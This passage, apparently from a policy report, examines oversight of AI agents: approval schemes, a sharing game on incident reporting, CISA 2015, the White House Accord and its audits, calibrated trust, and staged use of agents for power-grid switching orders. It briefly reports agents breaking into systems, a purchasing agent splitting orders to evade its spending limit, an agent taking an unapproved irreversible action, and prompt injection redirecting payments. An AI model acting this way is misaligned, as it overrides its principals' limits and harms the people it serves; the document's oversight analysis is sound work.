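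Asking a person to approve every action is not a good solution either. NIST warns that people who receive constant requests get used to clicking "allow" without reading them. Some AI companies are therefore trying "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions at the start. The hospital could let its agent reorder the usual gloves within a monthly budget but require individual approval for a new supplier, an unusual quantity or a changed bank account.

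Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt similarly says in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) that standards alone will not prevent abuse and that companies also need to keep testing how agents behave under attack. The hospital should also regularly compare the agent's orders with the gloves that staff actually use, because an agent with a valid identity and the right permissions can still order the wrong size.

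## Why members keep or break their commitments

Partnerships need members to report their own failures and open their records to auditors, even when staying silent would be easier. A distributor's software can reject an order without a valid token, but no protocol can make a company do these things. Whether members keep these commitments depends partly on what happens to those that break them.

### Promises, contracts and laws

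No court will enforce a voluntary commitment. Suppose a developer promises to warn the other members of an exchange whenever its agents enter someone else's systems, but then doesn't tell them about an incident. The other members can complain, expel the developer or stop sharing information with it. Customers who find out may also think less of the company.

If a company breaks a contractual duty, the other party can end the contract or sue for its losses. The hospital could sue its harness maker for reporting a fault later than their contract allows.

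A legal duty applies whether or not a company agreed to it, and a regulator or court can penalize the company for breaking it. New York's reporting law, for instance, will cover any developer that meets its definition, including one that has never joined a partnership.

A voluntary commitment can acquire some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertises a safety commitment and secretly ignores it may be breaking the law. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Buyers can also write a commitment into a contract. For example, the hospital could agree to pay its developer only while the developer has a current outside audit.

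### A sharing game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each learn something from a failure every month. Receiving the other's report is worth 5 to a developer, because it can fix the same fault early. Sharing its own report costs 2 in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. Each must decide without knowing what the other will do:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
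| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A and B play only once, A does better by withholding, whatever B does. When B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. When B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by sharing. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get nothing, although they could have had 3 each by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

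Repeated dealing can change the result, because A can stop sharing with a partner that cheats. Suppose each developer shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives next month's payoff relative to this month's, so that at *d* = 0.5 next month counts half as much. Sharing every month is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Withholding gives 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, which means *d* is 0.4 or more. For example, sharing is worth 6 when *d* is 0.5, but only about 4.3 when *d* is 0.3, which is less than the 5 from withholding.

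The 0.4 threshold is the cost of sharing divided by the value of a report (2/5). Developers would share at any *d* of 0.2 or more if legal protection reduced the cost to 1, but only at 0.8 or more if a risk of lawsuits raised it to 4.

A developer also keeps sharing only if it thinks another round is likely enough. Suppose it would value a guaranteed next round at 0.9, but thinks the exchange has only a 40% chance of lasting that long. Its *d* is then 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), which is too low for it to keep sharing. If both developers know which round will be the last, both will withhold in that round. Neither then has anything to lose by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never share.

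Cutting off a member forever is a harsh response to what may have been a mistake. The developers could instead suspend sharing for one round. A cheater would gain 2 in the first round and lose 3 in the next, so *d* would have to be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. Milder penalties therefore work only if members care more about the future.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, each developer knows when the other has withheld something. In reality, a member that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden several. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose its agents' takeover of the German wiki site until Reuters reported it. If *q* is the chance that a partner detects a withheld report, *d* must be at least 2/(2 + 3*q*). The minimum is still 0.4 if detection is certain, but it rises to about 0.73 if the partner catches one withheld report in four, and to about 0.87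 if it catches one in ten.

An auditor who compares a member's internal incident records with the reports it shared might raise the chance of detection from one in four to three in four. Developers would then share at a *d* of about 0.47. The auditor could do this without publishing any of the incidents.

Real members also differ in size. A large developer may know far more about its models than any one hospital can tell it. If the developer gains 1 from a hospital's report and loses 2 by sharing, it ends every round 1 worse off, however much it values future rounds. An exchange with many hospitals can solve this problem, because ten such reports are worth 10 to the developer. Otherwise, someone has to pay the developer to share or require it to.

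The game also includes only the payoffs to the two players. A warning might save a hospital outside the exchange from a loss of 50, but the table omits that loss. Two developers could even do well by warning each other promptly and telling their customers nothing. Members can therefore keep their commitments to each other for years without the partnership doing the public much good.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured the value of a typical incident report, and its legal cost alone could vary enormously.

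### Liability, confidentiality and competition law

Fear of lawsuits and of losing legal privilege can discourage a company from sharing reports, as it can during an investigation. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the industry, reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which investigated some of the 2026 incidents. A company might also reasonably worry that the more openly it deals with an outside investigator, the more the investigator will have to tell the government.

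Confidentiality is a separate problem because incident reports often contain other people's information. The record of the hospital's mistaken payment may include a supplier's prices, an employee's name and part of the developer's software. Even if the hospital is willing to describe its own mistake, it may need several organisations' permission to share the full record.

Competition law limits agreements between rivals that would leave customers worse off. Developers can tell each other that their models can be manipulated by a certain kind of hidden text without competing any less, but if they agree to delay their next models, customers lose products the companies would have raced to sell. In 2026, some AI companies asked for antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's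 chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both an exemption and more safety regulation.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust exemptions suggests. Miller points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller's argument is compatible with Ferguson's suspicion, which concerned limits on development. Most current partnerships exchange information about flaws and attacks, so they could manage with a much narrower exemption.

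### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

US law already has a narrow exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that an attacker uses, and "defensive measures", which are ways of blocking an attack. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that companies may exchange these without breaking antitrust law, and that the Act protects them from liability if they share indicators in good faith. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing under the Act does not waive legal privilege and that the Act limits the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement. The Act reduces the legal risk of sharing but does not oblige any company to share.

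In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress revived it retroactively in February and extended it again in September through a temporary funding law.

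The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate's version has no such provision, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with new restrictions on CISA, an agency whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. Another temporary funding law could extend the Act for a few more months. Congress was still negotiating over funding in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

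Repeated short renewals of CISA 2015 make it hard for companies to plan, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out. A company can't count on legal protection for a five-year sharing programme if that protection may soon end. However, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. The lapse was brief, and companies may have expected Congress to renew the law, so a permanent lapse could do more damage.

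The Act probably protects some reports about agents but not others. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the flaws they used and the servers they worked from were much like the details of any other intrusion. Hidden text that redirects a hospital's payment also comes from an attacker, so a report containing the text has a fairly good claim to protection. But if the hospital's agent splits an order to stay under its spending limit, nobody has attacked a computer system, so a report of the incident would be hard to describe as a cyber threat indicator, even though other hospitals could learn from it.

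One incident could also produce both protected and unprotected information. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, a developer would have stronger legal protection for sharing the address of a compromised server than for sharing transcripts of its agents' reasoning.

The House bill would not clearly close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), it would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, but a purchasing agent that oversteps its limits is not a cybersecurity tool. Lawfare (2025) published an argument for renewing the Act without changes, although some supporters wanted it to cover more kinds of information. A simple renewal would have been easier to pass, but Congress has failed to agree on a long renewal for more than a year anyway. Congress could add control incidents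 and near misses to the protected categories without changing the rest of the law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord describes four layers of control, and at a meeting on 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for them:

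| Layer | What the company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and ensure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
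| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and ensure repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers come from Mascellino's summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and the dates from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies had agreed on a timetable, but no deadline had arrived by early December, so they had not yet had to show any results. The timetable is still an improvement on the original text, which AI Central had fairly criticised for having no deadlines.

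The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official objects to the Accord's wording that "we believe each company should" adopt the four layers, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief.

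The Accord's last lines are firmer than those before them. The companies call the controls critical and say they "are committed to doing this", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). However, stronger wording would have made little difference, because the Accord sets no penalty for breaking it, appoints no one to decide whether a company has complied, and gives people who are harmed no right to complain.

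Outside auditing could be the most useful part of the Accord, because it could make broken commitments easier to detect. But companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common testing method. A company that commissions months of attacks on its agents and one that only pays someone to read its policies could therefore both say they had hired an external auditor.

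Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). It is a good question, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer. In US financial auditing, companies also choose and pay their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies and punish poor work. The Accord has no equivalent board for AI auditors.

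The government could still use other laws against a signatory. Baker Botts explains that the Super Intelligence Force is considering whether existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, so the report could list which companies met the deadlines.

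### What an audit law adds

Illinois passed an audit law in 2026. A company that skips an audit required by law breaks the law regardless of what it promised, while an Accord signatory that hires no auditor by 31 December faces only the White House's disapproval. An audit law can also apply to companies that never signed the Accord, whereas Baker Botts notes that the Accord's controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

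For a compulsory audit to be thorough, lawmakers also have to decide who is qualified to audit, which records the auditor can see, and who reads the result. If a law leaves these choices to the developer, the audits can be as weak as those under a voluntary agreement. The public could learn more from a good voluntary audit with full access than from a compulsory one that only checks whether the right documents exist.

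Signatories could make their commitment to an audit enforceable, as a law would, by writing it into their contracts with customers. A hospital could then stop paying a developer that missed its audit, without waiting for a regulator. A small hospital has little bargaining power alone, but a group of them or a government department could ask for the same clause.

### How well companies kept earlier pledges

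In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments, based on evidence the companies had made public. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

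The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could give credit only for what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero might still have good defences that it prefers not to describe. The study therefore shows that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises. In the sharing game, partners who cannot tell whether others have kept their promises need a much stronger interest in the future to keep cooperating.

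Homeland Security News Wire describes the Accord as less detailed than the 2023 commitments, so it may be harder to score. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company announced a process by 31 December, but they will learn much less about whether the process works unless the company publishes its auditor's findings.

Companies can also change a pledge openly. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic announced the change, but customers who had relied on the old pledge had no say in it.

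The sharing game suggests why such a pledge is fragile. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, much as a developer that shares alone gets nothing back. Supporters of the change could argue that one company's pause does little for safety if a less careful rival takes the lead. Even so, a pledge that lapses in a close race offers little protection when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

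By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. This is consistent with a company being willing to make a large sacrifice if its rivals do too. Companies sometimes make smaller sacrifices alone, as Anthropic did when it became the first to promise embedded evaluators.

### The case for voluntary bodies, and who is left out

Voluntary bodies can move quickly. The Accord's signatories planned to have outside auditors about three months after signing, while Congress failed for more than a year to agree on a long renewal of a law that both business groups and the administration support. Voluntary bodies can also change their rules when a new kind of incident appears. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the Accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation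 but leaves other questions unanswered.

Voluntary partnerships may hear about more incidents than regulators do, especially near misses. An engineer might describe a near miss to peers at another company but not to an agency that could fine her employer. The argument for voluntary reporting is weaker for serious harm, because victims need to know about it whether or not the company wants to tell them.

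Critics worry that voluntary agreements delay legislation. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal law, preferring self-policing. It held that view before the Accord, so the Accord probably did not cause the delay, though it could still prolong it. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the measures in law, and whether they support or oppose bills that would do so will be a good indication of their sincerity.

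Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that members set the terms of their own oversight, since the Accord leaves companies free to define its scope and scale. The board committee partly addresses this objection, since its members should be independent of the managers who run the controls. But directors owe their duties to the company, and a hospital that lost money to a faulty agent has no seat on the committee.

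Large companies may also shape later laws to suit themselves. AI Central argues that the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so a law based on the Accord would cost them little but burden smaller and open-weight developers. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by adjusting duties to the developer's size, as New York has done.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the Accord and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot. Amazon and Microsoft are only in the pilot, and Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord. Neither includes a hospital, a small developer or a consumer group. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult some of these outsiders, but consultation does not give them a vote on standards or access to auditors' reports.

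Partnerships could keep detailed reports confidential within a small group while giving outsiders a say in the decisions that affect them. Hospitals and consumer groups could help choose auditors and set minimum standards, and could read a summary of each audit, without seeing any unpatched flaws.

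## Trust in agents used in critical infrastructure

A power company will still have to decide for itself whether to give an AI agent access to its network, even if every company that signed the White House Accord hires an auditor on time. Power is part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger essential services. Customers usually have no say in whether a power company uses agents, so the company needs better grounds for trusting an agent than the reputation of the organisations behind it.

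### Trust, trustworthiness and justified reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that does not always follow from trust. For example, an engineer may trust an automatic controller but not use it because setting it up takes too long.

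Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, but *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that users' trust does not automatically match it. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automatic navigation system too much and did not step in when it failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and refused to use them, which undermined the benefits.

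Trust in an agent is well calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, and it should match for each task as well as on average. Suppose an agent plans routine maintenance well but plans badly during storms. An engineer who trusts it moderately for both will check too many of its routine plans and too few of the plans it makes during storms.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which it calls a contract, and that anyone discussing trust should state the contract. For example, a power company could test the claim that an agent never tells a crew to earth (ground) a line before someone has confirmed that the line is dead, whereas "this agent is safe" is too vague to test.

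Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One test is whether the trust would fall if the system got worse. If a manager trusts an agent because its screens look professional, she would trust it just as much after an update that doubled its error rate. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the agent works well today.

Operators are justified in relying on an agent if they have good evidence that it will behave as agreed in the conditions where it will work, and if they can tolerate the remaining failures. Even a very reliable agent may not meet this standard if one mistake could kill someone, though a mediocre agent may meet it if a person can easily check everything it produces.

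### How a partnership can raise trust without improving the agent

People often trust a stranger because of that person's profession or organisation. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because of the education and regulation that govern the whole profession. This trust is reasonable because the training and rules affect how engineers work.

Joining a partnership can increase trust in an agent without making the agent safer. Suppose an agent's developer joins a well-known security alliance. The agent still has the same faults, but a power company's managers see the alliance's famous members and feel more confident about buying it. Their trust would not fall if the developer released a worse version, because the developer would still be a member. Membership would be better evidence of safety if the alliance tested its members' agents and expelled companies that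 left serious faults unrepaired.

Technical staff can also place unwarranted trust in a model. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which data scientists did so despite partly understanding the models' mathematics.

A partnership can make an agent more trustworthy while its users come to trust it less. This might happen if an information-sharing exchange tells power companies about an agent's failures while the developer is fixing them. The companies' caution is reasonable until they have evidence that the repairs work. Partners should therefore measure their success by whether operators have become better at telling trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones, rather than by how much trust the partnership creates.

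### The argument that partnerships justify trust

NIST said its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, aimed to foster industry-led standards and protocols that "build public trust in AI agents". It worried that people would be slow to adopt agents without confidence in their reliability. The announcement gives no evidence that standards produce this trust, or that the trust would be warranted. A power company may be right to adopt agents slowly when there is limited evidence that they are reliable.

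NIST's expectation needs several steps before it becomes an argument. A partnership would justify an operator's reliance on an agent if all of the following were true:

1. The partnership produces evidence about the failures that matter to the operator.
2. The evidence comes from people who do not depend on the seller.
3. The evidence reaches the operator.
4. The evidence applies to the operator's own system.
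5. The operator can act on it.

Partnerships produce evidence relevant to critical infrastructure. CAISI's discovery that an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent would matter to any company whose agent reads outside material. But government institutes' published tests mostly use simulated email, bank accounts and computer networks, and an agent that passes them may still misread a substation diagram. Six government agencies also warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that current tests of agents' security can give different results after small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real use.

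This evidence is only partly independent. Government institutes don't sell agents, but developers decide how much access the institutes get, and the Accord's signatories can apparently choose their own auditors. Jacovi and colleagues add that an expert who vouches for a system may have nothing to lose if it fails. A power company can ask who paid the tester, what the tester could see, and whether the seller could change the findings.

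Much of the best evidence never reaches operators. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange does not include power companies, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Operators can still benefit if a developer uses a private result to fix its model, but they can't use results they haven't seen to make their own decisions.

The argument is weakest on whether the evidence applies to the operator's own system. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test deserves trust only if its cases resemble the ones the user will face, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the score measures what the user is relying on the system to do. Power companies have different networks, and each company builds new substations, replaces switches and rewrites its rules. A good result from one company may therefore not apply to its neighbour, and a company's own results go out of date.

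Whether an operator can act on a warning depends on its staff and contracts. For example, a warning that an agent misreads certain diagrams is much less useful if only the vendor can turn off the feature that reads them or restore an older version, or if the operator has nobody who can investigate.

All five conditions must hold at once. If the conditions were independent and a company were 80% confident of each, it should be only about 33% confident of all five (0.8⁵). In practice they are related, because a company with skilled staff can both test its own system and act on warnings. Strong evidence from a respected tester still cannot make up for a lack of evidence about the company's own network.

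The amount of evidence needed to trust an agent depends on its task. If an agent summarises maintenance reports, mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, so general evidence about the model may be enough. An agent that opens high-voltage switches requires much more evidence.

### What is different about infrastructure

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems. Failures of this equipment can cause injuries, such as electric shocks, that restoring a backup copy cannot undo. Because of this risk of injury, the document uses the word "safety" only for physical safety.

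Much of the equipment is also old, and CISA and its partners note that it often lacks computing power and standard data formats. An agent might receive readings in several formats, or none from some sites, and reach a confident conclusion from incomplete data.

When a service must run continuously, repairing an agent is as hard to schedule as installing a software patch. An AI system may also respond too slowly for some physical processes. If it controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices.

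Failures can spread from one sector to another. A power cut can stop a water company's pumps and leave a hospital without mains power or water. Agents in different sectors may also run on the same model. According to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a single attack on AI systems could therefore affect several sectors at once. This is plausible, but the examples in Johnson's article are physical attacks, in which drones struck Amazon's data centres and a Russian online retailer and disrupted internet services.

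A large power cut could also break the connection between a power company and the data centre where its agent runs. The company might then lose the agent when its staff are busiest, so they need to be able to restore power without it.

### Advice from five governments

The Australian agency wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, and they released it on 30 April 2026, according to NSA (2026). They sort the risks of agents into five classes. The examples and the last column below apply those classes to a power company:

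| Risk class | What can go wrong | Example at a power company | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that plans maintenance can also operate switches | The power company |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions too rarely or lacks internal barriers | The software checks the agent's permission at start-up and never again | The harness maker and the power company |
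| Behaviour | The agent pursues a goal in a harmful way or obeys an attacker | An agent with the goal of minimising planned outages postpones essential repairs | The developer, with help from outside testers |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A forecasting agent invents a figure and a planning agent relies on it | Several of the parties together |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | The logs show that an order changed but not why | Everyone who keeps logs |

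Partnerships can help most with the last three classes, where the evidence is likely to be scattered. They are less needed for excessive access, which a power company can remove in an afternoon without consulting anyone.

Most of the agencies' examples are hypothetical. In one, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool then uses the agent to approve payments, and the logs look legitimate. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident, in which an agent carrying out a task for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. An agent that opened the wrong switch to meet a deadline would make the same kind of mistake, with much more serious consequences.

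The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to deploy them in stages. An operator starts the agent on a narrow task with little access, keeps testing it, and then increases or reduces its independence. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents should not take high-impact actions without that approval.

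These recommendations seem to conflict, since the later stages matter little for an agent limited to low-risk work. The agencies probably mean that an agent can earn more independence within low-risk work, but that a person should keep control of anything more serious until tests and standards improve. But they set no threshold for moving from one stage to the next, so two companies with the same evidence could reasonably make different decisions.

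The agencies also suggest that operators have several agents check each other's work. This gives less protection if the agents run on the same model, because they may all misread a diagram in the same way. An agent running on a different model would be a better check, and an ordinary program with fixed rules would often be better still.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sharing threat information and test results with developers and governments to prepare for future risks. They do not suggest that belonging to a partnership is a reason to give an agent more access.

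### Advice on controlling physical equipment

The 2025 guidance on operational technology is stricter. In it, CISA and its partners say that AI systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment, because they are not reliable enough and can invent information. Simpler predictive models, which might spot a failing sensor, typically run close to the equipment, while language models run in the operator's business offices, sometimes with data copied from the control network.

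The agencies prefer a design in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. An attacker who takes over the agent would then have no direct path to the equipment.

The agencies recommend testing an AI system first on simple test equipment, then on a realistic copy that includes real hardware, and only then in live use. They also want operators to set a minimum performance level and return to ordinary automation or manual control if the system falls below it. This works only if staff can still run the equipment by hand, which takes regular practice.

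Operators should also demand safeguards from their vendors. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require a vendor to explain where its product uses AI, report any sign that the AI gives bad advice, and let the operator turn the AI off. These terms would give the operator some evidence and help it act, even if no partnership did. Small water companies may need to ask for these terms together, as small hospitals would for audits.

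### A power company and its switching orders

Before a crew repairs a power line, an engineer writes a switching order, a list of steps for disconnecting the line and making it safe. The steps might be to open the switches at both ends, lock them, confirm the line is dead, and earth it. A missing or misplaced step could cut off a hospital, or leave the line live while people are working on it.

Suppose a power company wants an agent to draft these orders and later to carry them out. It could proceed in four stages, each of which depends on a different claim:

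| Stage | Claim the company needs to support | Evidence that partners could supply | What only the company can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent drafts orders for past jobs, with no connection to the network | The drafts are correct | Developers' and institutes' tests of the model; mistakes reported by other power companies | Whether the drafts suit its own network and rules |
| 2. The agent drafts orders for real jobs and an engineer checks them | Engineers catch the remaining mistakes | Other companies' results from planting mistakes in drafts | Whether its own engineers catch planted mistakes on a busy shift |
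| 3. The agent carries out each step after an engineer approves it | Only the approved command reaches the equipment | Security tests of the model and tools; repairs to software flaws through the clearinghouse; standards for permissions | Whether the right switch moves in time on its own equipment, and whether staff can stop the agent |
| 4. The agent carries out whole orders alone | Dangerous failures are rare and other protections contain them | Combined failure records from similar companies | Whether its protections work when the agent fails, and whether staff can take over |

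For stage 1, the company can compare the agent's drafts with orders its engineers have already used. As with the hospital's agent, even if 300 drafts contained no dangerous mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. The sample should include cases involving storms, unusual layouts and recently rebuilt parts of the network, because easy jobs alone would make the agent look better than it is.

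Stage 2 depends as much on the engineers as on the agent. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's output even when they have evidence against it. Because of this bias, more dangerous mistakes can get through after the agent improves. Suppose the company issues 1,000 orders a year and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of its drafts. If the engineers catch 95% of these 20 mistakes, one gets through. Then an update halves the agent's error rate, but the engineers see so few mistakes that they check less carefully and catch only 80%, so two of the ten mistakes get through.

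The company could watch for this by secretly planting mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the engineers find, with a colleague ready to withdraw any faulty draft before anyone acts on it. Choosing suspicious people as checkers may not help. In an experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%. This is a single, unexpected result, but it suggests that the company should test how well engineers check drafts instead of guessing from their attitudes.

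At stage 3, an engineer's approval can go out of date. Suppose she approves a step at 2:00, a storm brings down another line at 2:05, and the agent carries out the step at 2:10. The agent has done what she approved, but it may have cut a hospital's only remaining supply. An ordinary program should therefore check the state of the network immediately before each step and block the step if anything important has changed. The company can build this check itself, and it will work whatever the agent has read.

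Partnerships cannot yet justify stage 4. If the agent chooses how to respond when something goes wrong, a language model is making a safety decision, which CISA and its partners advise against. If it only follows an approved list of steps, ordinary automation can do the same job more predictably. The agencies advise operators to consider established technology before AI, and at stage 4 that technology seems better.

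Engineers make dangerous mistakes too, and refusing a safer agent would also put people at risk, so the company should compare its error rate with and without the agent. Suppose its engineers make a dangerous mistake in one order in 2,000. The agent would have to handle about 6,000 orders without such a mistake before the company could be 95% confident that it was no worse, which would take six years at 1,000 orders a year. Twelve similar companies could reach that total in six months if they all used the same agent under the same rules. Few power companies have networks that similar, but they could start by agreeing on what counts as a dangerous mistake and how to record it.

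For now, the company has a good case for stage 1. It also has a case for stage 2 if its engineers reliably find planted mistakes, because drafting is low-risk only while the checking works. Stage 3 is more doubtful. The guidance on operational technology allows for AI control with a person involved, but the five governments advise keeping agents to low-risk work, and operating high-voltage switches is not low-risk.

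### Sector exchanges, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and CISA

Many operators get warnings through an exchange for their own industry. The water industry's exchange, WaterISAC, told its members about the new guidance on operational technology the day after it was published. Its notice, *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), summarises the guidance and adds an analyst's note that attackers are increasingly targeting this equipment. This advice was general, and a power company would learn more from a warning that a particular version of an agent misreads a common type of diagram.

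In February 2026, a group including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Some operators were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). The Alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

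The Alliance brings together banking, payments, telephone and energy companies, so it is well placed to plan for a failure that spreads between them. It is less obviously suited to helping one power company decide whether to deploy an agent. The members Geller names are also very large companies that can afford their own security teams.

CISA could do more for smaller operators, but the administration has cut its staff and funding, as Axios reported in 2026. The agency manages eight of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Johnson lists the federal help available to companies in these sectors, often for free, including security software, threat warnings and assistance after an attack. If the government stopped providing these services, JPMorgan could pay for them, but a rural power company might have to go without.

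Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector too, with CISA leading its cybersecurity. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that AI will affect so many sectors that its lead agency should already be able to coordinate across the whole government. This is a good reason to choose CISA. However, CISA would then be responsible for another sector with fewer staff, and without new money it might have less time for power and water companies.

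Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over who leads. The Commerce and Treasury departments have already taken on larger roles in AI, while CISA has no visible role in the Super Intelligence Force.

### Evidence that partnerships change trust or results

The claim that partnerships lead to justified trust in agents is still an expectation, even where the reasoning is sound. Neither NIST's announcement nor the two sets of government guidance include a survey or field study showing that partnerships help operators judge agents more accurately, or that members of partnerships have fewer agent failures. Geller reports that some operators have lost faith in the federal government, but that concerns their trust in a partner, not in agents.

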